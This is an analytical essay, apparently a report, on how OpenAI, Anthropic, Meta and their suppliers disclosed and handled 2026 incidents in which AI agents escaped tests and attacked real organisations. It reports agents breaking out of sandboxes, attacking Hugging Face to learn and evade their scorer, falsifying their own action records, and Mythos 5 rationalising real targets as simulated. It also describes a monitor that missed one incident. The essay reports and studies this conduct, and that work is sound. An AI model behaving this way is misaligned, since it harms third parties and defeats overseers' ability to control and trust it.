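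The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was much harsher a month later. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026), he accused the company of stalling, and of euphemism for calling attacks "interactions" in its latest statement. OpenAI wrote in the statement that most cases were of lower severity, and disclosed in an accompanying report that it had notified "dozens of third parties". Marcus called for a temporary shutdown of the company.

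The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish announced the same day that his team had found almost a million public web addresses left behind by OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face attack. He said the addresses exposed credentials and details of the attack that anyone could have used against Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report had come out a month earlier.

Some of this criticism is unfair to staged disclosure. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and was still reviewing old records in September. If it had waited until it had a complete account, Hugging Face and the public would have known nothing for months. Amir and his colleagues accept that a company may need a few days to assess an attack and repair the damage before it says anything.

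When a company discloses a fact late, readers can't tell whether it has just learned the fact or has known it for weeks. At OpenAI, both happened. When reporters or outside researchers supply several of the missing facts, people reasonably begin to assume that the company already knew the rest. The number of affected organisations was especially damaging because it rose so steeply between July and September. A range, or a plain statement in July that nobody had yet searched most of the training records, would have looked better by September than a small number did.

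### Is the confession an advertisement?

Some readers doubt such reports because they can also serve as marketing. A developer that says its model broke out of a sealed test and into another company is also saying that the model is very good at hacking. The SANS Internet Storm Center suspected marketing in OpenAI's first notice, as others had in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that something seemed off about AI laboratories' warnings and that he did not believe they were building things they had no idea how to control. Marcus quoted Huang and disagreed, because he thought the evidence that OpenAI had lost control was overwhelming.

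The suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because in the 2003 experiment an early confession stopped helping once jurors heard that it was a tactic.

Some details make the models look impressive. OpenAI's July notice described one of them as "even more capable" than a product already on sale. After the outside review, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident involved hundreds of agents, when people had imagined one or two.

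But the full accounts are poor advertising. METR explained that tens of thousands of agents had been running at once, some with budgets that lasted for days, and that the credentials they first used at Hugging Face were exposed on the internet. Anthropic wrote that its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A company that wanted to boast would have left out these details, along with the missed alerts and the failed repair. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI would have accepted a lawsuit from California in exchange for publicity.

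A short notice suits marketing better than a long report because it can mention what the model achieved and omit how much help it had. Vague accounts also let others exaggerate. Julie Nicholson of the technology company Advania said in August that she was struck by how human the agent had become and that it "chose to deceive people". In the cases METR had reviewed, agents that tried to falsify their records did so to fool an automated scorer, not people, according to their own reasoning.

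The reviewers admitted that their own work carried a similar risk. They had used AI agents to summarise the material and worried that the summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. According to Anthropic, somebody had left a connection open, and the models attacked real companies because they misidentified them as part of a simulation. Anthropic found it encouraging that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

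By 31 August, Anthropic had moved to a middle position, describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a longer assessment published later, Anthropic withdrew the central claim of its July post and regretted relying only on the models' own statements to describe what they believed.

The change was based on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5, the model that had published harmful software, kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded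 that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Anthropic now thinks that luck may explain the encouraging example, in which a research model stopped attacking by itself. In most of Anthropic's reruns, the model kept attacking.

Anthropic also published unfavourable results that no outsider could have demanded. Its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real.

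Anthropic blamed its July error on its wish to disclose quickly. That is believable, since it published a week after starting its search, and the later experiments clearly took longer. But a company can disclose quickly without offering an explanation. Anthropic could have reported in July what the models did and what they wrote in their reasoning, and left open whether the fault was mainly operational. Most of the facts in its first post have held up, but it had to retract the interpretation, which had made it look better than a competitor.

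The correction probably helped Anthropic with specialists, who could see that the company had volunteered a diagnosis less favourable to itself, but the wider public may not have noticed. In July, the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, left out Anthropic's point about the open connection. After the later assessment, The Next Web attributed the incidents to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, and wrote that the environment had accidentally lied to the model, "and the model believed it". That is close to the account Anthropic had just given up. The press paid little attention to the distinction either when it favoured Anthropic or when Anthropic withdrew it.

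### What outside reviewers could confirm

A company's account of an incident is more credible if someone independent has seen the evidence. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of AI security incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The review of the Hugging Face attack was a first large attempt at such an investigation, and the terms under which it was done affect how much it proves.

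Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. METR says that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a report based on only the first two days would have been much weaker.

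The reviewers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer for their test worked. Most reports had said they were stealing the answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate those within hours of finding each other. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. This finding is worse for OpenAI than simple theft because it means the agents were trying to conceal their cheating.

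METR also answered part of Forlini's complaint about the missing prompt. According to the reviewers, the instructions made clear that an agent could use only the intended weakness and would fail if it used another method, so the agents had not misunderstood a vague instruction.

#### Where the review stopped

The reviewers examined little from before 7 July, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of its investigation or its planned repairs. They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's own account is therefore the source for the missed warnings of May and June, which did its reputation the most harm.

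OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. To protect themselves, the reviewers stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. One of the removals they marked covered how the research model was trained and used, which OpenAI treated as intellectual property. OpenAI also added a question to the reviewers' list, asking whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The reviewers found that it had, which is convenient for OpenAI but is supported by the test makers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's targets are impossible to break in the intended way.

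The evidence had weaknesses that no contract could have fixed. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though the reviewers saw only small tests of the technique. The reviewers had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked the data where they could, tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

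The review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved in one week of July, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI handled the incident well. CrowdStrike was better placed to judge the intrusion itself, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its lawyers. Naming an outside investigator adds little credibility to a company's account unless the investigator is free to say publicly where the account is wrong.

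Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it more time as well as more access. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary. Expecting an outside review also gives a company a strong reason to recheck its own records. Before the review started, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for the reviewers when it noticed a batch that its July search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

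#### Omissions that nobody can see

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) had been sceptical of the regular reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that the August 2026 edition improved his opinion of the company because it contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would report them all. His improved opinion depended on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst, and readers without access have to guess whether it did.

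The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows why the condition is needed. Anthropic had removed one incident from the same report, although Claude had read the description and thought the incident was important and could be published in some form. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

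Mowshowitz reacted the way a company hopes people will when it volunteers bad news. He already assumed that every developer makes such mistakes, so he learned more about Anthropic's honesty than about its competence from the admission. A customer who had assumed that the models were under control would mostly learn that they were not.

### Companies without traded shares

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they made their disclosures in July and August, so nobody can repeat Amir's comparison for them. Investors in private companies agree on a price only when they buy or sell a stake. That may be months after an incident, and by then a new model or a large contract may have changed the price far more than the incident did.

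Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, but they are so large and have so much other news that a small effect on their share prices would be impossible to detect. In Amir's sample of 143 disclosed attacks, shares fell by an average of a third of one per cent over a few days, which was too little to distinguish from chance even with that many cases. Shares in a big technology company often move by more than that in an hour.

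Companies have better evidence, such as how many customers cancelled or asked for new security terms and how many job candidates withdrew, but they rarely publish it. Even with those figures, an analyst would have to separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the disclosure. OpenAI's critics were angry about what its agents had done, how long the company took to notice and how it described the incident. A customer who left in September could have left for any of these reasons, and the analyst can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept quiet.

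## How do competitors use a disclosure?

Competitors can use a company's incident report to compare themselves favourably with the company, win over its customers, lobby governments, or learn about its systems and unreleased models. In July 2026, AI companies made comparisons and lobbied in public within days of the first disclosures. There is much less evidence of sales campaigns, or of rivals learning trade secrets.

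### Anthropic compares itself with OpenAI

At the end of its July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and then listed four ways in which its own incidents were "quite different". The comparison used information that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier.

The list starts with Anthropic finding the incidents through a "proactive review" before the victims had noticed them. But Anthropic began the review because of OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI deserves some of the credit. The victims' unawareness is also a doubtful advantage, since it means nobody had warned them, in some cases perhaps since April.

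Anthropic accurately contrasts its own open connection with the new vulnerability that OpenAI's agents exploited, but the contrast can count against either company. OpenAI's agents look more dangerous because they had to defeat a barrier, while Anthropic's supervision of tests looks worse because its test machines had no working barrier.

Anthropic later withdrew its third point, that its incidents were mainly an operational failure. Its July post already contained evidence against that claim. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the harmful package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026.

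The last point in the post's closing list is that Anthropic's newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic left out its earlier warnings that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that even this model went too far before stopping.

Anthropic also left out a comparison that favoured OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, while Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday.

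Even so, Anthropic used its rival's disclosure with restraint. It did not mention products or prices, and it encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. The comparison was also soon out of date. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not have been the cause.

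The comparison did not persuade everyone in the trade press either. SecureWorld treated the two companies' incidents as one problem in its headline, *Second Lab, Same Failure*.

### The campaign for open-weight models

Hugging Face's first notice gave supporters of open-weight models a strong argument. When commercial models blocked its forensic work, the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

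The obstacle was real, but the advice also suited Hugging Face's business, which depends on people sharing and downloading open models. However, when Hugging Face published the notice, it did not yet know whether the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, opponents of open release would have had the more persuasive argument.

Z.ai benefited without having to campaign. TechNode (2026) reported that the incident had unexpectedly put the company and its model "in the spotlight".

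#### From a letter to an alliance

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI named its own agents as the attackers, technology companies published an open letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and a count of more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, but it does not mention Hugging Face.

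The companies had other reasons to write the letter. Fortune (2026) linked it to the release of Kimi, another Chinese open-weight model. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, noted a report from 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. The letter also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which is unrelated to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models. The companies would probably have campaigned anyway, but the incident gave them a better example.

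Nvidia cited the Hugging Face incident on 27 July, when it launched an industry group to develop open tools for cyber defence. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the incident as proof that defenders need open models, and asks regulators to treat such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face joined the alliance, as did JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited to get online.

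Nvidia also releases models, but it does not compete with OpenAI the way Anthropic does. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* pointed out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, so it benefits when many companies build and run models. It also noted that Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the alliance's founding members.

#### How the story changed

Hugging Face had written that it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attacker's actions. Nvidia said the model helped Hugging Face analyse them "and contain the intrusion". Perrigo went further and wrote that Hugging Face had been able to detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model.

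According to Hugging Face's notice, the company's own monitoring system detected the attack, and staff contained it by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The analysis may have helped staff replace credentials because it showed which ones the agents had touched, so Nvidia's version is exaggerated but has some basis. Perrigo's version does not match the notice.

Nvidia also omitted Hugging Face's remark about safety measures and did not mention the access to less restricted models that OpenAI had announced for Hugging Face six days earlier.

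#### The same incident as an argument for caution

People worried about open-weight models drew the opposite lesson. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that these models become harder to control as they improve, because a developer cannot recall or update them after release. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presented the escape of OpenAI's models as a real-world test of that argument. Perrigo reported that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack, and that many people expected worse attacks once the open models caught up.

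Amodei said in a statement that he had never called for a ban on open models and would not support one. He wanted governments to test all models above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release.

Both sides could cite the same disclosures. Supporters of open models cited the investigation after the attack, and those who wanted tighter controls cited the attack itself. Hugging Face included a caveat in its report, but a company can't control whether lobbyists repeat its caveats.

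The campaign may not have influenced the decision it was aimed at. According to The Next Web, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said that Washington was debating Chinese theft of intellectual property, not open versus closed models. If he was right, the problems Hugging Face had with its forensic work were irrelevant to that debate.

### Sales campaigns

No AI developer is publicly known to have cited another developer's 2026 incident in an advertisement or on a sales page. Sales staff may have raised the incidents in private meetings. A public campaign would have been risky because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed incidents by September, and any of them could have responded to an attack by citing the attacker's own incidents.

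The nearest example involves two competing suppliers, Cloudsmith and JFrog. On a sales page for companies that run JFrog's software themselves, Cloudsmith says they had to install the fix for Artifactory's "recent zero-day" (a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists) on their own. It adds that attackers could give themselves administrator access to any installation without the fix.

This probably refers to the flaw that attackers exploited in September, not the ones OpenAI's agents found. The description closely matches a Toolradar entry on the September flaw, which also let attackers create administrator credentials. Cloudsmith therefore did not need OpenAI's report, since JFrog's advisory and outside researchers' descriptions of the attacks would have given it enough information.

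Two earlier cases from outside AI show what an open sales campaign looks like and how much it can achieve.

#### Google and Microsoft, 2024

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major incidents for the US government, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May, Google cited the board's findings in marketing for its office software, Google Workspace, and offered special terms to organisations that switched from Microsoft.

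Google's best material came from the government review, which found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had disclosed the intrusion in July 2023 but had not said this about itself. A competitor can quote such a finding more safely than it can interpret a company's own account, because customers trust the review board more than they trust either seller.

Microsoft's own disclosure added to the damage in one respect. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later realised it had no evidence for this but did not correct the post until March 2024, and the board criticised the delay. If Microsoft had written in September that it did not know how the hackers got the key, Google would have had one less criticism to quote.

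The board also described how Google rebuilt its security after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Google itself had announced the attack in January 2010, and 14 years later that disclosure and the visible repairs that followed had become a selling point.

Google's campaign brought no visible rush of customers and did not noticeably slow Microsoft's growth. Microsoft reported that paid business seats for Office 365 grew by about 7% in the year to June 2024, close to the previous quarter's rate. This does not prove that the campaign failed, because large organisations take years to change their office software.

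#### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Competitors began trying to win over CrowdStrike's customers, even though nobody had attacked the company. The *Financial Times* reported in August that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, had complained of "shady" efforts to scare those customers. Tomer Weingarten, the chief executive of CrowdStrike's competitor SentinelOne, blamed the outage on bad design decisions.

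CrowdStrike's competitors did not need a technical account of the outage, because travellers could see the crashed screens in airports. CrowdStrike published a preliminary review within five days and a full root-cause analysis on 6 August. The company explained that a new detection rule used 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20, and that it had not released this type of update to customers in stages.

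The analysis confirmed that CrowdStrike's testing had been inadequate. It also let CrowdStrike respond specifically to the claim that its whole design was unsafe, because customers could see which checks had been missing and ask whether the company had added them.

Few customers left CrowdStrike. In the quarter to October 2024, it kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue, down less than half a percentage point. But it also gave customers extra products and subscription time, and many had long contracts, so nobody can tell how much the root-cause analysis helped.

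In both cases, competitors' campaigns used material that the company could not have kept secret. SentinelOne could have pointed to the crashed computers even if CrowdStrike had published nothing, and Microsoft could not have stopped the government's review.

### What rivals learn about unreleased models

A detailed account can also help competitors that never mention it in public. In its first notice, OpenAI revealed that it had a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SANS, a security training organisation, OpenAI also disclosed which hacking test it was running and that it allowed network access only to an internally hosted package manager. The models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way out.

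OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat conference in August apparently indicated how much computing power the incident involved. JFrog wrote afterwards that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to running 10,000 AI chips for 12 and a half days. A competitor can use such a figure to judge how much computing power OpenAI uses for experiments and whether its own tests are large enough to reveal similar behaviour.

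Competitors could also learn from Anthropic's July post that the company had an unreleased research model and which hacking benchmarks it used. Anthropic also disclosed that it had tested the models with their safety training but without the filters it adds to released products.

None of this would let a competitor copy a model. OpenAI removed the most valuable information, how it trained the research model, from the outside review. In the clearest known example of a rival learning from a disclosure, Anthropic used details from OpenAI defensively, to build simulated tests for Claude. There is no known evidence that a competitor copied a capability or changed a launch date because of an incident report, though a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it.

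Competitors can also work out facts that a company has withheld. OpenAI did not name the flawed software on 21 July, but Mark Cash, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, quickly suggested that it might be JFrog's. *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day* (Asuncion, 2026) reports that OpenAI's description matched JFrog's Artifactory and that JFrog had mentioned leading AI laboratories among its customers. An engineer at a rival laboratory could probably have made the same guess about OpenAI's internal systems, and perhaps other guesses that never became public.

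### Do rivals gain from a breach or share the damage?

An incident can send customers to a company's competitors or make customers distrust the whole industry. Researchers have looked for both effects with event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price around a piece of news with the change in the wider market.

Michael Ettredge and Vernon Richardson studied the attacks that overwhelmed several large websites in February 2000. They reported in a 2003 paper that shares in internet companies that had not been attacked also fell, apparently because investors concluded that similar companies faced the same danger. Shares in internet security companies rose.

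Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan (2004) found that breached companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, while sellers of security products gained about 1.4%. Humayun Zafar, Myung Ko and Kweku-Muata Osei-Bryson (2012) compared breached companies with competitors that had suffered no breach. They found signs that the damage spread to competitors, but no sign that competitors benefited.

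The size of the breach may decide which effect is stronger. Kelly Martin, Abhishek Borah and Robert Palmatier (2017) found that a breach usually hurt a company's closest rival too, but that the rival could gain if the breach was very large. The CrowdStrike outage, though not a breach, fits this pattern. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% on the day and SentinelOne's rose about 8%. Investors could see that CrowdStrike had made a very costly mistake and its competitors had not.

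Most of this research suggests that an AI developer is unlikely to gain much from a competitor's incident. In 2026 the developers had similar products and, in four cases, the same outside tester, so customers had good reason to think what happened at one could happen at another. Anthropic's closing list can be read as an attempt to change that impression by showing that OpenAI's problem was different.

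The findings also suggest that security companies gain more reliably than direct competitors. Firms such as Elastic used the Hugging Face intrusion to demonstrate their products. But these studies measure reactions to news of a breach, regardless of who revealed it. They do not show whether a detailed voluntary account helps competitors more than a short notice does.

### Suppliers named in other companies' reports

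A supplier has less control than the company disclosing the incident, which decides when to name the supplier and how to describe its part. JFrog and Irregular were both suppliers in this position in the summer of 2026.

#### JFrog

JFrog's shares fell 7.95% on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's notice and almost a week before anyone confirmed that the flawed software was JFrog's. Investors were apparently reacting to Cash's guess, although he had also written that the incident would not be especially damaging even if he was right. Another possible cause is that Morgan Stanley had downgraded the shares a day earlier because of their high price.

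JFrog came under suspicion even though OpenAI withheld the name for a week, and for several days JFrog could not easily respond without also telling attackers where to look.

JFrog confirmed its role a day before OpenAI named it, as Security Affairs noted in *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. In its post, JFrog praised the two companies' cooperation, emphasised how quickly it had fixed the flaws, and pointed out that its cloud customers were already protected. In August it added that OpenAI had a fully repaired system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog did not specify which event it meant, and OpenAI later dated the first warning signs to May.

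On JFrog's earnings call of 6 August, one analyst asked whether the incident had delayed any sales, and another, Cash, asked how customers who run the software themselves had reacted (transcript in JFrog, 2026). The chief executive, Shlomi Ben Haim, answered neither question directly. He said that the incident could become a "tailwind" for JFrog's cloud service if customers came to see the cloud as safer. He also said that part of the problem lay in how a customer configures its systems and restrains its models, which indirectly gave OpenAI some of the responsibility.

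*What JFrog (FROG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Rich, 2026) reports the next quarter's results, which show no general loss of business. In the table, net dollar retention is what existing customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier.

| JFrog | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 53% | 60% |
| Growth in revenue from self-managed software over a year | 9% | 6% |
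| Net dollar retention, last four quarters | 121% | 124% |
| Customers worth more than $1 million a year | 97 | 112 |

Ben Haim had hoped for the slower growth in self-managed software and faster growth in the cloud, but the incident may not have caused the change. JFrog was already encouraging customers to move to the cloud, and it attributed much of the growth there to AI tools that produce more software. The September attacks, which exploited a different flaw, may also have persuaded some customers to move.

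Similarly, the fall in JFrog's share price on 22 July had no visible lasting effect. The price reached a record in August, after OpenAI had named the company, fell by more than a quarter, then jumped 35.3% to a new high in November, according to Globes' *JFrog stock jumps to new record after Q3 results* (2026).

#### Irregular

Irregular was in a weaker position than JFrog, which could release a repaired version of a product that customers use for many other purposes. Irregular's business is running tests safely, and that was what had gone wrong.

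Anthropic and Meta, both clients of Irregular, described the fault differently. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, calling the fault a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and listing checks that it and Irregular could have made. Meta attributed the fault to a misconfiguration by Irregular and accepted none of the blame itself. Both developers had an interest in how readers divided the blame.

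News reports tended to shift more of the blame to Irregular. SecureWorld placed the misconfiguration on the evaluation partner's side, although Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between itself and the partner. The summary of *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) attributed Meta's incident to "a blunder by its evaluation partner".

When Irregular replied that the cases were all the same issue, it also confirmed that a single mistake had affected several of its clients. It could not easily have given a fuller account, because much of the evidence was its clients' transcripts and the names of companies that the clients' models had broken into.

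Outsiders cannot measure what the disclosures cost Irregular, because the firm has no listed shares and publishes no quarterly results. Anthropic, at least, did not drop it immediately. In the post that named Irregular, Anthropic thanked the firm for helping with the investigation and wrote that it looked forward to their "joint work on security".

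## Can a disclosure be used against a bidder for a contract?

Rivals have more formal ways to use a published incident against a company in a public tender than in a sales call. The buyer has to check each bidder, score the offers against announced criteria and defend its choice if a losing bidder complains. The incident can come up at each step.

There is no publicly known tender from 2026 in which a buyer or a competing bidder raised an AI company's disclosed incident. Buyers could easily have heard of the incidents. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, for example, covered Anthropic's three cases for readers in the defence sector, but mentioned no contract. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. US agencies keep most of their bidder assessments confidential, and the office that hears complaints can take 100 days to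 decide one. Some large federal AI purchases were also not ordinary competitions. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced deals offering those agencies ChatGPT and Claude for $1.

### Where an incident can enter a US tender

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchases by US federal agencies. In 2025, the government began rewriting it through temporary texts, which nearly all agencies have adopted and will use until final rules take effect. On 18 September, the government proposed formal versions of Part 9, on the fitness of bidders, and Part 15, on negotiated contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The comment period ended on 19 October.

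#### The responsibility determination

Before signing, the contracting officer must find the bidder "responsible", meaning fit to receive a contract at all. Under the government's rewritten Part 9 (*FAR Overhaul*), the bidder has to prove this, and the officer must reject the bidder if the evidence is unclear. Among other things, the bidder needs a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics, and the necessary operational controls and technical skills.

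A company's own post-mortem can be evidence on all of these points, because Part 9 lists publications among the sources an officer may consult, alongside government databases, customers and suppliers.

The officer must presume that a bidder is unfit if it has recently performed a contract badly, unless the cause was beyond its control or it has taken corrective action. This presumption would probably not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and not under a contract. An officer worried about the attack would more likely ask about OpenAI's operational controls. OpenAI's account of the alerts its staff dismissed would then count against it, but its list of repairs would help.

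A developer's incident can also matter in another company's bid. Many agencies buy AI from a main contractor that builds a developer's model into a larger system. The main contractor generally has to judge whether its subcontractors are fit, but the contracting officer may ask for written evidence of this or judge their fitness directly.

If the contract is above a set value and the officer rejects an otherwise winning offer because of the bidder's performance record or ethics, the officer must record the decision in a federal database within three working days. The record normally becomes public 14 days later, so other buyers can see it. This requirement does not cover a rejection for weak operational controls, which is the more likely reason after an escaped test.

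#### The past performance score

Past performance is a bidder's record on earlier contracts, which the buyer scores when it compares offers. Agencies write assessments of their contractors and store them in a shared system. Before the overhaul, a contractor had up to 14 days to comment on an assessment or rebut it.

An agency rates the work done under its own contract, so an incident in a developer's laboratory does not automatically lower any rating. It could lower one if the same agent disrupted a government customer's service, or if the developer had to suspend the service for repairs. A poor rating may now affect more than the choice between bidders. According to USFCR's *What's Changed in Past Performance Evaluation*, a post by a company that advises federal contractors, the rewritten rules let agencies use these assessments throughout a purchase. That presumably includes deciding whether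 to extend a contract.

AI developers that are new to government work may have no assessments. An officer may not find them unfit for that reason alone, but will have less evidence to weigh against a widely reported incident.

#### The technical security score

Evaluators score security only to the extent that the solicitation, the document that invites offers, makes it a criterion. If the criteria include how well bidders detect and handle incidents, a detailed post-mortem is directly relevant and may help or hurt the bidder. An evaluator could lower OpenAI's score for letting a test continue after an alert, but raise it for later identifying which monitoring system would have caught the agents.

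In many tenders, the buyer awards the contract to the cheapest offer that meets its requirements. Security is then pass or fail, and a bidder gets no extra credit for a good account of an incident or for having repaired its systems well. Solicitations also differ in when bidders must comply, and National Law Review's *Government Accountability Office Tackles Cybersecurity* advises contractors to check whether they must meet cybersecurity rules when they submit an offer or only later.

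#### The chance to answer

The overhaul has weakened a bidder's right to respond to adverse information about its past performance. Under the old Part 15, an agency that opened discussions with a bidder had to raise any such information that the bidder had not yet been able to answer. The official guide to the new text, *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15*, puts this information under "clarifications", which are optional, so an officer may ask one bidder to explain without asking another. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) also describes these exchanges as broader but discretionary.

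If the agency asks a bidder about an incident, the bidder can explain what happened and send supporting documents, but it cannot change the substance of its offer. For example, it could describe a safeguard it has already installed but could not add a new one. If the agency then opens full negotiations, it must tell each remaining bidder about any deficiency or significant weakness in that bidder's offer, and the bidder may revise the offer. But an agency can award the contract without negotiating if it said in the solicitation that it might.

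A company with a known incident should therefore explain it in the offer and not wait for a question. A published account helps because the officer can check the offer against it. It may also correct errors the officer has picked up elsewhere, such as the claim that Hugging Face detected its intrusion only with a Chinese model. An evaluator may now also rely on an AI model's faulty summary of the company's post-mortem, and the company may never find out. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

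#### A rival's protest

A losing bidder can protest the award to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A timely protest usually stops work on the contract until GAO decides. The protester may argue that the agency scored the winner's security or past performance too generously, but GAO reviews only whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation, and does not rescore the offers.

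Arguing that the winner was not responsible is harder still, because GAO normally leaves that judgement to the contracting officer. It makes an exception if the winner failed a specific standard in the solicitation, or if there is evidence that the officer unreasonably ignored available, relevant information.

A published post-mortem makes this exception easier to invoke, because the protester can prove that the information was available. It also makes the award easier to defend if the officer read the account and wrote down why the repairs were good enough. The award is at risk if the officer never looked at it. A bidder that has published a post-mortem therefore benefits from mentioning it in the offer, even if nobody asks, because the officer then has a reason to address it in writing.

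A protester could also argue that the agency should have considered the disclosure when it evaluated the bidder's past performance. GAO has held since the 1990s that evaluators may not ignore information "too close at hand", such as their own agency's bad experience with a bidder. But GAO has mostly applied this rule to contracts the evaluators knew about, so a protester could not count on GAO to extend it to a disclosure on an AI company's blog.

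### Protests about a winner's record

GAO decisions that turn on a winner's security breach are hard to find, and the closest precedents concern other failings.

The most useful GAO decision for a protester is *FCi Federal*, from October 2014. The US immigration service had awarded a contract for office support to a subsidiary of USIS, which carried out background checks on government employees. FCi Federal, a losing bidder, argued that the contracting officer had not properly considered a Justice Department complaint accusing USIS of fraud in those checks. GAO upheld the protest. The complaint came from the government and bore directly on the company's honesty, so it was much stronger grounds for a protest than a company's report of an escaped test would be.

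USIS had also announced a cyberattack on its own network in August 2014. GAO based its reasoning on the fraud complaint, but the attack contributed to a separate loss of business. The Office of Personnel Management, USIS's main government customer, halted the company's work the same month and decided in September not to renew its contracts. USIS objected that it had detected and reported the attack itself, but its prompt reporting did not save the contracts. Nobody can say how much the attack contributed, because the fraud case and the company's earlier vetting of Edward Snowden had already damaged its reputation.

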